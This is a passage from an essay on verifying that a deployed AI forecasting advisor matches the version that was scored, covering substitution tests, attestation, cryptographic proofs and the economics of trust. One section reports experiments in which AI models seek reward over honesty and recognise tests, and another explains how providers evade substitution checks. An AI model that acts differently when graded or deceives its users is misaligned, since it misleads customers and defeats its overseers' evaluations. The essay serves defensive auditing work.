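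The votes were real, and the score was accurate for the model that received them. But the score was a poor guide for anyone who downloaded Maverick, and readers can't tell from the word "experimental" that the public version will behave differently.

Arena's rules of April 2026 require a provider that wants a score listed before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The provider must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score. If it misses that deadline, the model is removed until Arena can retest it at the public endpoint, the address that ordinary customers' software uses. Arena also removes a model if the released version differs from the tested one.

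Under these rules, Meta would have had to make a false written statement to get the same listing. But the rules don't specify how Arena would discover a difference. They also let providers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for the test, so the same model could behave differently in the provider's own app. And providers need to keep the tested model available for only 30 days.

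### When the name stays the same

Companies often change a model, its instructions or its safety filters without changing the product's name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

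Ristea and Mavroudis also studied a code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the configuration that produced them. They collected 69,600 observations from six model names over two months. None of the names consistently led to the same configuration, including the dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed, but a record keeper can't use these codes to confirm that customers get the system it scored.

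A company's app and its developer interface can differ too. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on common voter questions, collecting 151,872 answers (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October's data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

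Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The testers said they got comparable results on the web version. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of the error rate. The objection is still reasonable in principle, because most voters use the app. A keeper could settle this by sending the same questions through the developer interface and the app. With 300 questions through each and an error rate of about a third, the keeper could measure the difference in error rates to within about eight percentage points.

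### How outsiders check for substitution

Outsiders can test whether a service runs the model it advertises if they have a genuine copy for comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a statistical method:

1. Send about 25 prompts to both the service and the genuine copy, and collect about ten answers to each prompt from both.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
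3. Add the average number of matches between two genuine answers to the average between two of the service's answers. Then subtract twice the average between one answer of each kind.
4. Check whether the result is larger than chance would produce if both sets came from the same model.

Suppose two genuine answers match in 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers also match in 12, and a genuine answer and a service answer match in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the service ran the genuine model, the result would be close to zero.

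In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the originals. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers disclosed that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose services all passed. A service that fails isn't necessarily worse, because how much a service differed from the original was only moderately related to its accuracy on coding problems.

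A dishonest provider can evade this test by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model. The table shows the paper's results for other methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | A model from another company | A compressed version, or a model told to give another name |
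| Training a classifier on the text | A different model | A compressed version (about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing) |
| Running a known benchmark | A much weaker model | A compressed version, or a provider that sends recognised test questions to the genuine model |
| Comparing the probabilities given to each token | Even small changes to the model | Any change, if the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities |

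*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that is better at detecting partial substitution. The test calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A few very surprising answers in an otherwise normal batch suggest that another model wrote them. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But it almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. An operator that quietly went back to an older version could also escape detection.

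All of these tests except asking for a name or running a benchmark work best with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Outsiders can still compare a reseller with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three unofficial resellers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints it tested failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google but only about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (2026), which tests for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, found mismatches at 7 of 28 resold endpoints. An operator that buys access from a reseller could therefore unknowingly sell a different advisor from the one it tested.

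A forecasting advisor may also include search tools and a method for combining several answers, in addition to a language model. *AgentProv* (2026) covers part of this by identifying models from the tools they choose. More simply, the record keeper could buy forecasts as an ordinary customer at the moment the advisor submits its official answers, and compare the two. If repeated runs of one advisor typically differ by five percentage points, but the purchased forecasts differ from the official ones by 15, the keeper could detect the mismatch with a few dozen questions, before any outcome was known.

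Showing that the public version was less accurate would take longer. Detecting a gap of 0.02 in the Brier score would take about 350 questions, under the same assumptions as for detecting an edge over the market.

### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

An operator that cooperates can provide stronger evidence through remote attestation. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's operating system can't read. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software running there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the value of this evidence depends partly on how much one trusts the manufacturer.

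*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose signed software includes fingerprints of the model's files and loads only files that match them. A record keeper could publish the fingerprints of the version it scored, and customers' software could check for them before accepting an answer.

This protection doesn't have to slow a model much. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The main obstacle is that providers don't offer it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but don't make it available through their main AI model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option.

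Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected area. It can confirm that the model's files are unchanged, but an advisor may still get worse search results or different instructions from outside.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a hardware manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), describes a design in which the provider publishes a commitment to its model, hidden instructions and method of choosing words. The provider then attaches a proof to each answer, based on random checks of the computation. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the model.

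At the proof's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or substitute almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Limiting this cheating to a tenth of the computation or tokens would require 2,073 random checks instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times the resources.

Proofs are also slow. One of Song's prototypes took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than any leading model. The figures in *Sable* (2026) work out to roughly 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters, but that system can't yet keep a model's weights secret.

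### Systems that behave differently when graded

Even proof that a customer is using the same model doesn't show that the model behaves the same way outside a test. Developers often train models by having an automated grader score their answers, and a model can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that satisfy the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

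A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

These were not the models that OpenAI released, and the experiment didn't measure whether forecasts get worse when nobody scores them. But it gives record keepers a reason to check, because an advisor that behaves similarly might give careful probabilities in a tournament and then tell customers what they want to hear.

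Models can also notice clues that they are being tested. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found that its own software had revealed a benchmark's name to AI agents through file paths, a problem the researchers have since fixed. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, some models recognised the experiment itself as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

Forecasting test questions are easy for an advisor to recognise. ForecastBench sends out its questions in large batches, and FutureEval gives every model on its leaderboard the same prompt. The best defence is to mix unannounced test questions into ordinary use. The record's keeper could open customer accounts, ask questions in a customer's words ("I have a meeting on Friday, will my train run?") and score the answers later. An advisor that can't tell which questions will be scored has to treat every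 question as if it might be. The keeper could also ask the same questions in an announced test and publish the difference between the two scores.

One commercial system charged $8 per forecast, so 350 hidden questions would cost $2,800 at that price. Keeping them hidden is harder because, as Cai and colleagues warn, a provider could watch for repeated or familiar test questions. An account that asks only about events with clear outcomes would also look suspicious. Real customers could donate their conversations instead, but many of the questions in them would have no checkable answer.

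Hidden questions can also miss occasional cheating. Suppose an operator gives a tenth of its customers a cheaper model whose Brier score is 0.05 worse. The average score would worsen by only 0.005, and detecting that would take more than 5,000 questions under the earlier assumptions.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

An operator that lies only when a lie is very profitable is harder still to catch. The economist Joel Sobel studied this problem in his 1985 paper *A Theory of Credibility*. In his model, a decision-maker repeatedly takes advice from an adviser who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. After each decision, she finds out whether the advice was true. An enemy has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, because this keeps her trust, and to lie when the stakes are high enough. After the lie, she knows the adviser is an enemy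 and never trusts that adviser again.

Suppose an operator earns a fee of 1 in every period in which customers trust its advisor, and has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that income one period later is worth 5% less to it. Its future fees are then worth:

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19

If customers are certain to discover a lie and leave, the operator gains from any lie worth more than 19. The operator might make that much by recommending an investment it wants to sell. The threshold is lower for an operator that expects to close soon. If it has only ten more periods of fees left, it gains from any lie worth more than 7.6.

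A public record can strongly deter lying because it lets everyone find out about a lie. If 1,000 customers each pay a fee of 1 and the operator lies to one of them, it loses 19 when only that customer finds out and leaves, but 19,000 when they all do.

Sobel assumed that people can recognise a lie afterwards. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque dropped this assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), which considers people such as financial journalists and company insiders. These people have imperfect information, so even their honest advice is sometimes wrong. A liar can therefore pass off a lie as an honest mistake, lose only some credibility, and lie again later. If each lie has only a 20% chance of driving customers away, the expected loss in the example falls from 19 to 3.8.

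It takes many questions to detect this kind of liar from its score. Suppose an honest advisor's calls are right 80% of the time, and a dishonest one makes the same calls but reverses one in 20. The dishonest advisor is still right 77% of the time. Even if the keeper knew that an honest advisor would score exactly 80%, it would need about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

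### Why a long honest record says little about rare cases

A correct answer is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest advisor would have been less likely to give it. Suppose a customer is 90% sure that an operator is honest. If dishonest operators lied on half of all questions, ten truthful answers would make the customer 99.99% sure. But if dishonest operators always told the truth on ordinary questions, as Sobel's enemy does, the customer would still be only 90% sure after 10,000 truthful answers.

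High-stakes questions may also be missing from the record. If one question in 1,000 gives the operator a chance to profit from a lie, a record of 350 questions has a 70% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that an advisor lies on fewer than 1% of such questions, a record keeper would need about 300 of them without a lie, which would take a record of about 300,000 questions.

Keepers should therefore score high-stakes advice separately and publish how many such questions the score covers. The stakes here are how much the operator could gain, which may have little to do with how important the question is to the customer. The commuter's advisor may have answered 2,000 questions about trains honestly, but that is weak evidence that she can trust it with her pension if its operator earns commission on the funds it recommends.

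### Making a lie cost more than it earns

Customers can also limit how much they rely on an advisor until its operator has enough to lose. Suppose customers pay for an advisor only once it has a record of 20 periods, and an operator that gets caught can start again under a new name. An operator that gets caught then loses the difference in value between its current account and a new one.

| Periods on the record | What the operator loses if caught |
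|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 or more | 12.2 |

A sensible limit on reliance would rise with the length of the record, keeping the possible gain from a lie below the figure in the second column, but it should eventually stop rising. After 20 periods, a longer record gives this operator nothing more to lose, so even a perfect record of 500 periods doesn't justify trusting the operator when it could gain 100 from a lie.

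For larger decisions, the operator needs to put more at risk. Suppose a lie would earn the operator 100, and it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing both its deposit and future fees worth 19. The deposit must then be at least 181, which brings the total at risk to 200 and the expected loss to 100. Legal liability can work the same way without tying up money in advance, but only if the operator has enough assets or insurance to pay.

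An advisor should not be punished simply for being wrong, since honest forecasts of 80% are wrong one time in five. It is fairer to penalize something an investigator can establish, such as a secret financial interest or the use of a different model from the one promised. Where even this is too hard to prove, a record keeper may need to remove the temptation, for example by barring operators from betting on the events their advisors forecast. Bénabou and Laroque similarly concluded that restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed when people can't easily check whether insiders are telling the truth.
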